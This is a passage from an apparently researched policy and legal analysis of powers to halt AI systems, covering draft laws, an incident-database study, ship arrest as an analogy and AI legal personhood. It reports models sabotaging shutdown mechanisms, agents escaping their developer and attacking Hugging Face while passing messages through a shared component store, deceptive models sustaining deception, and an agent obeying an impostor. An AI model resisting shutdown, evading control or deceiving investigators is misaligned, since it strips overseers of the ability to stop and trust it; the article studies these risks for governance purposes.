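Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the company has shared privately with members of Congress, would allow a halt only after a judge approved it. According to the law firm Baker Botts' note *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only when the danger was foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to seek a halt, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

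Baker Botts observes that no disclosed incident has yet caused harm on that scale, which suggests the power would rarely apply. An official could still act before any deaths or damage occurred, because the test concerns foreseeable risk. The June order would almost certainly have failed the test on the public evidence, which may be part of the test's appeal to Anthropic.

Federal workplace inspectors already have to go to a judge first when they find workers in imminent danger, and American courts can hear an emergency application within hours. By Anthropic's account, more than four hours passed on 12 June between the government's first phone call and the arrival of its letter. A judge could have read a short application in that time. A court could also have acted in the three days between the agents' return to the internet in July and their attack on Hugging Face, but nobody had recognised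 the danger and told the government.

A judge would not have been the main cause of delay in either of the two American cases. This favours the court-first model, though two cases are not many, and an agent copying itself onto new servers might leave much less time. The Clean Air Act covers both situations by allowing an emergency order only when a lawsuit would come too late. None of the proposals here combines lawsuits and emergency orders in this way, although doing so seems the most natural compromise between Anthropic's draft and the California report.

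Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since backed stronger powers over models before their release. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his outline of 30 November includes independent safety testing, with government authority to block models judged unsafe. The outline mostly concerns slowing the development of new models, and he still opposes a general pause. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, replied that slowing down was not enough.

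### The British amendment: switching off the data centre

In the United Kingdom, Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in spring 2026. Eleven MPs backed it, as did Control AI, which also campaigns for the American kill switch bill. According to TechRound, which relied on reporting by Computer Weekly, the amendment would let the Secretary of State turn off data centres or AI systems that created a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. The risk could come from a cyber attack, a hostile state or an AI system able to attack computer networks by itself.

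The amendment covers preparation more fully than most of the American proposals. Data centre operators would have to install systems that let them obey a shutdown order and take part in emergency exercises. They would receive notice before a shutdown wherever possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. After an incident, they would have to put monitoring and other safeguards in place before resuming operations.

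An order to a data centre works even if the AI company refuses to cooperate or nobody knows who owns the agents. It would also stop someone running a downloaded open-weight model on rented machines, which an order to the model's developer could not do. Perez recommends this kind of emergency authority over computing infrastructure because control of an AI agent is divided among so many companies.

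The UK power would apply only within the country, so a model switched off in Slough could keep answering British users from Virginia or Ireland. Andrea Miotti, Control AI's founder, defends the power partly as a way to stop anyone developing superintelligent AI in Britain, and it suits that purpose much better than stopping a chatbot that runs mostly abroad.

Shutting down a data centre would also cut off its other customers. One building may hold a hospital's records, a bank's payments and a retailer's website beside the machines running the dangerous system, so cutting off its electricity could itself endanger the essential services the amendment is meant to protect. Supporters can answer that the legal power also covers individual AI systems, and that an operator can usually disconnect one customer's machines and leave the rest running. That is true of a cloud company that manages its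 own servers. But an operator that only rents out space and electricity may not know what its tenants run, and an AI system spread over several tenants' machines would be even harder to isolate. Exercises would show which operators can disconnect only the dangerous system, and whether a minister may ever order a whole building shut down should depend on the results.

TechRound reported that the government had not approved the amendment. The House of Commons rarely passes amendments that ministers oppose, so the amendment probably mattered more for putting the idea before Parliament than for its chance of becoming law.

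### What a court can put right afterwards

| Proposal | Who decides first | When a court comes in | Required showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California report | State officials | After the order, if the developer challenges it | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing human control |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Sponsors promise due process | Serious and immediate danger |
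| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge | Before any halt | Near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| British amendment | Secretary of State | After the decision, in the High Court | Catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life |

Three of the four tests use words such as "serious" and "catastrophic" without saying how likely the harm must be. This vagueness does little damage when a judge must rule first, but it is more worrying when an official can act alone, because the company then learns what the words mean only after it has lost its service. Critics would point to the June order, in which officials treated a narrow jailbreak as a national security emergency.

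Defenders can reply that environmental and workplace laws have used words like "imminent" and "substantial" for half a century and that courts have managed to apply them. But a court reviewing a pollution order can look at measurements and established safe limits, and nothing comparable yet exists for jailbreaks. Anthropic's figures would be less exact in practice than they look, since nobody can tell in an afternoon whether a flaw might cause $800 million or $1.2 billion of damage. A written statement of the evidence, made when the order is issued, would probably help a reviewing judge more than a number in the statute.

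Late court review also cannot easily undo an order's effects. Legion's lawsuit over the June shutdown ended before any judge had ruled. California's temporary injunction would help, because a court could restore a model within days without first deciding the whole case. A judge would still hesitate to restore a model when officials warned of catastrophe, particularly if some of their evidence were secret. Customers would be worse placed than developers, because accounts of the California report mention only a developer's right to challenge an order. Neither that report nor the British amendment, as reported, offers compensation for a mistaken shutdown, although people can claim damages when police detain them unlawfully.

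The case for halting a model before a court rules is that wrongly waiting could do more lasting harm than wrongly shutting it down. An unnecessary shutdown of a few days costs money and disrupts people's work, but most of that can be recovered. A model that helps someone release a pathogen, or spreads beyond its developer's reach, may do harm that no later order can reverse. This argument is strong for the first few days but weakens once officials have had time to test their suspicion and a court has had time to hear them. Yet neither the California nor the British proposal, as reported, sets an expiry date for an order.

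Nik Kairinos, who runs the monitoring company RAIDS AI, supports the British proposal but told TechRound that a system that needs switching off entirely has already given warnings that somebody missed. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the July intrusion supports it. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs about six weeks earlier, when revoking a few credentials might have been enough.

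## What the cases share, and what 1,213 recorded incidents add

Lawmakers who propose emergency orders expect officials to match the measure to the danger. The table compares the main cases so far on the five elements that a law can grade, and also shows who received each order and how operation resumed. It omits the July intrusion at Hugging Face because no authority issued an order.

| Case | Trigger | Measure | Decision-maker | Duration | Review | Recipient | How operation resumed |
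|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Four suspected breaches of privacy law | Ban on processing data of people in Italy | President of the Garante | No end date | The Garante's own board, within 30 days | OpenAI | Seven conditions met, after four weeks |
| Cruise, August 2023 | Blocked streets and a collision with a fire engine | Half the fleet | Cruise, at the DMV's request | Until the DMV finished investigating and Cruise took corrective action | None | Cruise | The October suspension overtook it |
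| Cruise, October 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian; the company withheld video | Suspension of driverless service | DMV | No end date | DMV hearing on request | Cruise | Never |
| Tesla Autosteer, December 2023 | Crashes and weak checks on drivers | Software update | Tesla, after a federal investigation | Not applicable | Second federal inquiry | Tesla | Autosteer never stopped |
| Grok in Southeast Asia, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | National blocks | Ministry or communications regulator | "Temporary" | None reported | Internet providers | Company commitments, after 5 to 22 days |
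| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A demonstrated jailbreak | Licence needed for foreign nationals, which led to a full shutdown | Commerce Secretary | Until a further letter | None in the letter | Anthropic | New filter and promises; Fable back after 19 days |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Cars in closed freeway lanes | Ban on freeways | DMV | No end date | DMV hearing on request | Waymo | Not yet |

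Only the two Cruise rows show a measure rising with the harm. Cruise had to halve its fleet after its cars blocked streets, and had its permits suspended after a pedestrian was injured. The injury was not the only reason for the suspension. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the department learned from another government agency that the car had moved again after its first stop. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended the permits 11 days later. Waymo's record also looks like escalation, from a voluntary pause in the spring to an order in the autumn, but the November incidents injured nobody and were a recurrence of the earlier fault.

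In the other cases, the available law or what a company could technically do affected the restriction more than the harm did. American recall law required only a remedy from Tesla after years of crashes, whereas the GDPR let the Garante ban the data processing that ChatGPT depended on because of privacy failings. Internet providers could block all of Grok or none of it, and Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones.

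The weakest columns are duration and review. No order in the table set an end date, and where a review existed, it stayed inside the agency that had given the order. Resumption looks a little better. The DMV enclosed a form for requesting reinstatement with Cruise's suspension. The Garante explained in *ChatGPT* (2023), its statement of 12 April 2023, that its order would no longer be urgent once OpenAI had met the conditions. That ties the end of a measure to the reason for it, which is what a suspended company most needs to know. But the Garante published its conditions almost two weeks after the order, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic set no conditions for resumption.

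### How Perez counted stops

Seven well-known cases are a poor sample, since most are well known because somebody acted. Perez looked for other cases in the AI Incident Database, the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative's public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI systems.

The May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400. Each read the database's summary and up to eight reports per incident without seeing the other's answers. They answered three main questions:

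- Was the AI system central to the harm?
- What, if anything, stopped the system?
- If nothing did, could anything have stopped it, and what was missing?

The first question removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. Perez fixed the questions before the models coded any of the 1,400, and registered a procedure for settling the models' disagreements before applying it to the whole set. Perez had already looked at the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents before writing that procedure. Perez settled many contested cases personally and others by rule, and resolved the rest against the article's argument, for instance by counting a doubtful stop as a stop.

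In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

- **Private decisions, 76.** Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after it began posting racist messages.
- **Agency or government orders, 58.** The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.
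- **Court orders, 41.** A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022.
- **Infrastructure cut-offs, 34.** A platform or cloud provider cut the system off.
- **Technical cut-offs, 32.** A mechanism inside the system stopped it in real time.

A kill switch in the strict sense therefore accounts for 13% of the stops and under 3% of all incidents. Courts and agencies together stopped a system in 99 incidents, or about 8%.

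The 80% figure depends on what counts as a stop. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count. A 2016 incident in which a security robot knocked over a small child in a Californian shopping mall is therefore recorded as "no stop", although the mall took its robots off patrol within days. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 does count. The distinction between the two cases is hard to see. A broader definition would probably raise the number of stops, though most of the added ones would have come too late for the people already hurt.

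### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

Perez divides the 972 incidents without a stop into two groups. In 340, someone could have used an available stop and did not. In the other 632, no stop was available, but one would have been possible if someone had first created a legal power or built a technology. Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. Because all 1,213 incidents met that standard, it is probably too easy to meet to tell us much.

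Of the 632, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked technology. Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists and litigants documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution had the job of suspending it, and the courts that heard challenges allowed its use to continue.

Even where authority was missing, the operator could often have turned the system off at any time, but nobody could force the operator to do so. Whether to call such a stop "available" or "absent" is a matter of judgement, and the two models disagreed on 273 of the 972 cases. Where no other rule applied, Perez called the stop available, so the figure of 632 is lower than it would otherwise be.

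The overall figure also hides a reversal:

| Among the 632 incidents | Lacked legal authority | Lacked technology | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System with no autonomy | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

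How long each harm lasts probably explains much of the difference. A biased scoring tool runs for years, so an authority with the power to order it stopped has ample time to do so. A collision is over in seconds, and only a device inside the car or robot that detects the danger could interrupt it. Giving regulators more powers would do little to protect the person in front of the car, though it could keep the rest of the fleet off the road the next day.

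The study defines "agentic" broadly enough to include self-driving cars. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked a technical means of stopping, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents of the kind that attacked Hugging Face. The physical group is also mixed. Chatbots and similar systems accounted for 18 of its 51 technical gaps, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance and presents it as exploratory. It provides decent evidence about cars and robots but very little about software agents.

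That may change. The AI Incident Database (2026) added incidents 1471 to 1618 between May and July, most of them too late for the study to include, and its summary has a group for AI systems that act on accounts, infrastructure or money. Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted a stop. A Cruise car pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

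Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for the rest. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Licensing might explain part of the difference, since robotaxis need permits and most chatbots do not.

### How far the figures can be trusted

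In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. The models can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen because they were hard or high-stakes, and changed the coding in five.

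The finding that most incidents had no stop holds up well. Of the 677 incidents that the models coded identically without help from the rules, 83% had no stop. The division into legal and technical gaps is much less reliable, and Perez gives no separate agreement figure for it.

Its main weakness is a coding rule for deepfakes and similar material. Whenever AI-generated content spread through platforms, the models had to record the gap as legal, on the reasoning that the victim mainly lacked a removal duty enforceable across borders. The gap could as easily be called technical, because platforms lack a reliable way to screen such content beforehand, as Perez's own coding instrument acknowledges. The rule settled a disagreement between the models in 78 cases, and Perez found that recording those as technical would cut the legal share from 80% to 68%.

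That test leaves out the cases in which the models applied the rule themselves. Claude cited the rule in its stated reasons for 331 of the 506 legal gaps. Without those 331, legal gaps are a modest majority of what remains, at 58%. Counting the 331 as technical gaps would reverse the result. The finding that most AI harms lack a legal power to stop them therefore depends partly on deepfake cases.

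The database also holds only reported incidents. A firm that notices a fault and quietly switches off its system seldom makes the news, so the true share of dangerous systems that somebody stops may well be higher than 20%. The mix of harms in the database differs from the mix in the world, because deepfakes and public blunders attract more reports than a faulty benefits calculation, and half the incidents date from 2024 or later.

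### Forty instruments, seven with a binding stop

Perez also surveyed forty instruments written mainly to govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to be able to stop one. They are the EU AI Act, South Korea's two framework acts, Vietnam's law, China's rules of 2023 and 2026, and California's AI Transparency Act. Under the Californian act, a company that licenses its AI generator to others must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, but the generator keeps running for everyone else.

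Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for action against a system in operation; the others provide for cutting off a service or a use of the system. None of the forty specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Most of those that set a trigger either leave the company to judge the risk itself or require a breach that somebody has already found before the authority can act. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding development or release, but not for halting a model that is already running.

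Seven out of forty sounds worse than it is, because the forty include voluntary standards that could not bind anyone, and Perez counts thirteen state laws on companion chatbots separately. Counting those laws as one item would give seven out of 28. None of the thirteen requires a company to end a conversation with a user in crisis, but a failed California bill, the PAUSE Act, would have come close. After a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The bill combined a defined trigger, a measure limited to one user and a condition for resuming, which most of the forty do not, although the moderator would have worked for the company.

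The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so it misses California's graded restrictions on robotaxis. None of the measures in the table at the start of this section relied on any of the forty instruments. Officials have more power over AI than the survey suggests, but it comes from laws written for other purposes, which helps explain why the measures were so loosely matched to the harms.

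### Restrictions against full stops

The data cannot show whether graded measures work better than full stops, which Perez did not set out to test. The coding records what stopped a system, but not how much of it stopped, for how long, or what happened afterwards. A ban on freeway driving and a total shutdown would both count as agency orders, if the freeway ban counted as a stop at all.

The study also cannot count mistaken shutdowns, the main problem that milder measures should reduce, because a catalogue of harms caused by AI systems is unlikely to include a safe system that an official switched off by mistake.

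The cases in the table don't fill the gap. Two partial limits, Cruise's halved fleet and Waymo's spring pause, were followed by worse trouble at Cruise and the same trouble at Waymo. But a full stop of Cruise in August 2023 would have helped only if it had lasted until October or led engineers to the fault in the pull-over manoeuvre.

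## Whom an order binds when the AI system is not a legal person

Every order against an AI system so far has gone to an organisation, such as OpenAI, Waymo or an internet provider. The system was the object of the order, like a refinery in a closure order. It had no duty to obey and no right to appeal because it is not a legal person, meaning an entity, such as a human or a company, that can hold legal rights and duties.

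*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the legal status of AI systems treats them as objects, not legal persons. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) reports that Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU and Switzerland all refused to name an AI system called DABUS as an inventor, on the ground that only a human can be one. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and rejected it, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

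Directing an order to a company usually helps the authority, since a company has an address, money and staff who can carry out the order. This works less well when the company cannot stop the system or when nobody can find the company.

### How a court arrests a ship

Courts have long restrained things without making them persons, and ships are the best-known example. A ship can do great damage while its owner hides behind a shell company in a country that ignores foreign courts. A claimant can therefore bring an action *in rem*, Latin for "against the thing", and have the ship arrested. The Federal Court of Australia's *Admiralty and Maritime* quotes a 2004 judgment explaining that, without arrest, legitimate claims would very often go unpaid.

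In the United States, under the 1985 text of the *Supplemental Rules for Certain Admiralty and Maritime Claims* in U.S. Reports, a judge first reviews the complaint and, if it appears to meet the conditions, authorises a warrant for a marshal to serve on the ship. In an emergency a court clerk can issue the warrant without this review, but the plaintiff must later prove that the matter was urgent. Anyone who claims an interest in the ship is entitled to a prompt hearing, at which the plaintiff must justify the arrest.

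The owner can free the ship by posting security, which is money or a guarantee that will cover the claim, according to Chambers' *Shipping 2025* (2025). If nobody frees the ship within 14 days, the claimant must normally publish a newspaper notice, according to UK P&I Club's *Arrest of Ships in USA*. An owner whom the court cannot find may learn of the case from the notice.

Lawyers have argued for over a century about whether the defendant in a claim against a ship is the ship itself or its owner. In 1987, a fire broke out among munitions being shipped to the Indian government. India sued abroad for the part of the cargo that the crew had thrown overboard and won about £7,200. Before that judgment, it had started a claim in London for the whole cargo, worth about £2.6 million. It served the London claim on a sister ship, which the owner's insurer freed by giving security. India argued that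 the foreign judgment did not bar this claim because the ship was a different defendant from the owner. According to Casemine's *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd*, the House of Lords treated the idea of a ship as defendant as an outdated fiction. India's claim failed because the owner had been the defendant in both actions.

Teare, in *The Admiralty Action in Rem and the House of Lords*, objects that this view cannot explain the maritime lien, a claim that stays attached to a ship after its sale. The new owner may lose the ship over someone else's debt. Teare's point matters more for AI than the choice of theory does, because a model can also be sold. An order attached to the model would still apply after a sale, but one addressed only to the original provider might not.

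Neither theory gives a ship rights. Alexander and colleagues point out that American courts have heard cases against 422 casks of wine and a consignment of "Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness" without giving either legal standing. These cases are meant to bind everyone with an interest in the property, including people who are absent or unknown.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, propose a similar procedure for AI agents without a traceable owner, in which a court could seize the agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software. These researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, regard the arrested ship as a kind of person. Alexander and colleagues deny this, but a court could use the procedure without deciding who is right.

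Release would have to work differently for AI systems than for arrested ships. Ship arrest protects a claim for money, so a financial guarantee can fully replace the ship, but a deposit from the provider does not make a model that helps people break into computers any safer. A guarantee might be enough to release a faulty pricing tool, because its victims can be repaid. For anything more dangerous, the authority needs evidence that the system has been fixed.

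### Six places to stop an agent

A language model only produces output. If someone asks an AI agent to send an email, the model writes a request, and a separate program, which holds the account password, sends the message. Different companies often run the model and the program. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt a running agent.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a stop there leaves |
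|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry or use another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud company | Somebody can start the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program keeps going with actions already under way |
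| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover who acquires chips, not how they are used |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere remain, and the logs may be damaged |

The July intrusion at Hugging Face revealed another site, a shared store of software components that the agents had been using as a message board. None of these stops recalls an email already sent or reverses a payment already made.

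No law that Perez surveyed provides for a halt at several sites at once, and none in force covers the servers on which a deployment runs, the processors or the power supply. Perez sees this as a basic mismatch between the law and the technology. The practical problem is somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because a provider that runs its own model can cut off every agent that depends on it, whoever deployed them. Anthropic did so within five hours in June 2026. But this also cuts off thousands of agents that are working properly. Revoking a single misbehaving agent's passwords is much milder, and only its deployer or the services it uses can do that. The choice of whom to order therefore also determines how severe the order will be.

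The EU AI Act divides the duties to stop a system among several parties but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. Perez observes that the Act sets the order in which some of these parties must inform each other, but not the order in which they must act.

Article 25 of the Act can also place the duty to act on a company with limited ability to do so. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a staffing agency sells the biased hiring tool from the earlier example under its own brand, while the original maker still runs it on its own servers. The agency then replaces the maker as that system's provider. If the Dutch authority orders a correction, the agency can stop selling the tool and close its customers'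 accounts, but it probably cannot retrain the model.

The maker must cooperate with the agency and give it "reasonably expected technical access", but these duties mainly concern showing that the system meets the Act's requirements rather than stopping it. The companies can allocate the work differently by contract, though the separate duties on providers of general-purpose models do not transfer. An authority should not have to depend on a contract it had no part in drafting. Lawmakers could fix this by letting the authority order whoever runs the system to help, whichever company counts as the provider.

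Voluntary cooperation is the alternative, and it has a mixed record. When the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit." Agreeing on a plan would be even harder if one of the companies stood to lose customers by carrying it out.

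### Open weights and unknown owners

Once a provider has published its model's weights, an order against the provider changes very little, because it cannot reach the copies that other people hold. Perez found no law addressed to model hubs such as Hugging Face. The closest is a 2026 Chinese rule that requires app stores to remove offending companion chatbots. An order to a hub would slow the spread of a model but would not stop people who already had a copy from using it.

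The authority would then have to turn to the people running copies, or to the cloud companies that rent them machines. The largest open models need expensive hardware, which most users rent, so orders to cloud companies could reach many copies of them. Such orders would not reach a small model running on someone's own computer. This matters less for dangers that only large models pose, but a small image generator can produce fake nude pictures.

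Some researchers have proposed building the control into the processors, which would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. This reverses the rule for detained suspects, who go free by default, because a chip would stop even if nobody suspected its owner of anything. That might be acceptable for a few very large data centres, but it would give whoever renewed the authorisations great power over everyone else.

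Sometimes the authority does not know who owns an AI system. OpenAI took four days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. A victim can usually respond on its own machines without knowing the owner, as Hugging Face did. To stop the agents elsewhere, an authority could borrow from ship arrest and order a cloud company to freeze the software running on particular machines, preserve the records and publish a notice inviting the owner to come forward. The authority could do this without knowing who owned the software, as long as it knew where the software was running.

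Other agents may have no owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents that somebody sets up to act on their own behalf from those that outlive or become detached from their owners. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They think requiring every agent to have a registered owner or guardian would not solve this, because owners die and people can hide behind anonymous companies and decentralised networks.

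Even the ownerless agent in the example runs on a rented server. The hosting provider can shut the agent down, and a court can order the provider to do so. The hard case is an agent spread over so many machines that no provider hosts more than a fragment of it. Making that agent a legal person would not help anyone find the fragments.

### Proposals for legal status

Brensing, an independent researcher, argues for limited legal personhood. When a learning system does something its developer did not programme and its operator did not choose, blaming either of them may become a formality, unconnected to who made the decision. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Brensing's example from finance is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms caused a market collapse that nobody intended. Legislatures made companies and foundations legal persons because it was useful, not because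 they are conscious, and on this view they could do the same for AI.

Brensing would place each advanced system in an operating company with a defined purpose, owned by a holding company under human control. The operating company could own property, sign contracts and appear in court, while the humans behind the holding company would keep ultimate liability. This structure would help with suspension because an order could always be addressed to a company with assets and records, and a regulator might restrict the company's purposes without dissolving it. A pilot using EU limited companies is in development.

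However, the legal person in this scheme is a company, which the law already recognises. The scheme would mainly help by keeping one system's money and records separate from the rest of its owner's business. It would do nothing about agents outside the scheme, which are the ones nobody can trace.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, thinks that legal personhood for AI would widen the accountability gap it was meant to close. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell a victim to sue the car, which owns nothing. Companies are groups of humans whose decisions can ultimately be traced, but an AI "person" could serve as a front for its builders. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes the same risk as a "liability shield". Chesterman accepts that most legal systems could make AI a legal person but argues that none should do so at present. Chesterman instead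 proposes code that investigators can trace, strict duties of oversight, and a requirement that companies set money aside for possible harm.

Brensing's holding company is meant to answer this objection by keeping humans liable. This works only if courts enforce that liability, and they already struggle, under company law, with owners who use a company to avoid their debts. If the liability were fully enforced, the victim would sue the same people as today.

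Legislatures in Idaho and Utah have declared that AI is not a legal person, according to *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), which calls these laws reactive. The laws mostly confirm what judges would have decided anyway. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, expect courts not to grant personhood without supporting legislation. The laws may also miss the likelier route, because a ban on AI personhood does not necessarily prevent an AI system from controlling a company in practice. In 2016 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that an autonomous system could in theory run an American limited liability company, because the rules for forming one do not expressly require a human.

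In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating AI agents as "legal actors" with duties but no rights, rather than as legal persons. Such agents can already read laws and reason about them, so the law could impose duties on them directly and require companies to build agents that refuse to break it. The proposal is strongest for government work, where officials' legal immunity often makes it hard to sue after an unlawful act. Under this approach, an agent would halt when it received a valid suspension order, even if its operator was unknown or wanted it to continue. An order to a company could not ensure this in either case.

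The evidence so far suggests that nobody should rely on an AI system to obey a shutdown order. Perez describes tests of 13 models in over 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Putting the instruction in the system prompt, which takes priority over user messages, made most models more likely to resist. Those situations were contrived. In a benchmark of realistic tasks, models resisted shutdown in only about 16% of cases, one of the lowest rates for any misbehaviour it measured, but that is still far too high for an emergency stop.

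An agent can also obey the wrong person. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent with a legal duty to obey stop orders would need a reliable way to tell a regulator from an impostor. Such a duty might usefully supplement an order against a provider or host, but it would be dangerous as a replacement.

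Alexander and colleagues separate two kinds of legal person that this debate often confuses: fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates, and natural persons, such as humans, who already exist and whom the law only recognises. Recognition as a natural person, which they call legal identity, brings basic rights such as the right to life and due process. They argue that treating some future systems as objects could make the law incoherent if those systems are sufficiently advanced and distinct as individuals, for instance when people try to marry their robots or leave them money.

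The two kinds of legal personhood would have opposite effects on powers to suspend an AI system. A legislature that created a fictional AI person could, as with companies, also set the terms on which officials might suspend or dissolve it. An AI system with legal identity could object that switching it off violated its own rights, and officials might need grounds closer to those for detaining a human. A bill that made AI "a legal person" without saying which kind could accidentally weaken emergency powers.

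### A hearing, a defender and money for claims

If an AI system were a legal person, it would have a right to a hearing that its provider could not waive, which could matter when the provider no longer cared about the outcome. General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis, and a company might similarly decide that a suspended model was not worth defending, even if hospitals or small businesses relied on it. But the customers would be the ones harmed. Admiralty courts hear anyone with an interest in an arrested ship, and an AI law could do the same for a suspended model. Legion could then have challenged the June order in a prompt hearing instead of starting a lawsuit.

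The system would also need someone to represent it. Novelli and colleagues compare one possible legal status for AI systems with that of children, who are legal persons but need a guardian to sign contracts or go to court. Leibo and colleagues discuss New Zealand's Whanganui River, which has been a legal person since 2017 and depends on human guardians. A similar guardian could argue for keeping a model in service when its provider would not. Parliament or Congress could create that office without giving the model any rights.

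A detained suspect can also give the police their own account of what happened. An AI system might produce an account of its conduct, but investigators would have to treat that account with suspicion. Perez cites a 2024 study in which models that had been deceptive kept up the deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions. Logs that the system could not alter would be much better evidence.

Requiring assets is the most practical of the three changes. Leibo and colleagues revive the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could set aside for a slave's business, with the owner's liability limited to the amount in it. The modern version would require an agent to have insurance or a deposit before it can operate, which would give victims something to claim against when the owner is missing. But the Roman limit also protected owners, so an AI version should treat the deposit as a minimum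 and leave identifiable owners liable for the rest.

Some scholars argue that AI agents would behave better if they owned property, because they would have something to lose. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent facing a penalty could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as dishonest directors close an indebted company and open another. Regulators would have to make identities hard to replace before fines could deter agents.

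### Whose interests the authority must weigh

An authority applying the rule of proportionality compares the harm a measure prevents with the harm it causes. For now, only harm to people and organisations counts. A provider may lose revenue, and users may lose a tool. A measure can also protect or harm third parties. The women in Grok's fake images needed protection from the system, while patients could suffer if a shutdown disabled software at their hospital.

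Lawmakers have given little attention to third parties in the second position. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a full shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and Perez found only one other proposal that accounts for the harm a stop could cause.

People whose interests are at stake do not always have a say in whether an AI system is suspended. Under the EU AI Act, anyone who suspects a breach may complain to the market surveillance authority, which need only take the complaint into account. A person affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role. Neither right lets a job applicant demand the suspension of a hiring tool that marked them down, or lets an employer who depends on the tool oppose its suspension. These gaps affect people now, whether or not legislators change the legal status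 of AI.

### Uncertain moral status and the case against deletion

Moral status is separate from legal personhood. An entity has moral status if its own interests matter, for example because it can suffer. Brensing points out that companies can hold legal duties without having moral status, and that animals can have moral status even though they cannot hold legal duties. If an AI system turned out to be sentient, a legislature could therefore protect it as it protects animals, by imposing duties on humans.

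Nobody knows how to establish whether an AI system has experiences. Brensing bases an argument for new institutions on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not excuse inaction when the possible harm is serious or irreversible. The principle also supports a much more modest rule for suspension, that an authority should prefer a stop it can reverse. Engineers can store a suspended model's weights and run it again, but deletion is final if no other copy exists.

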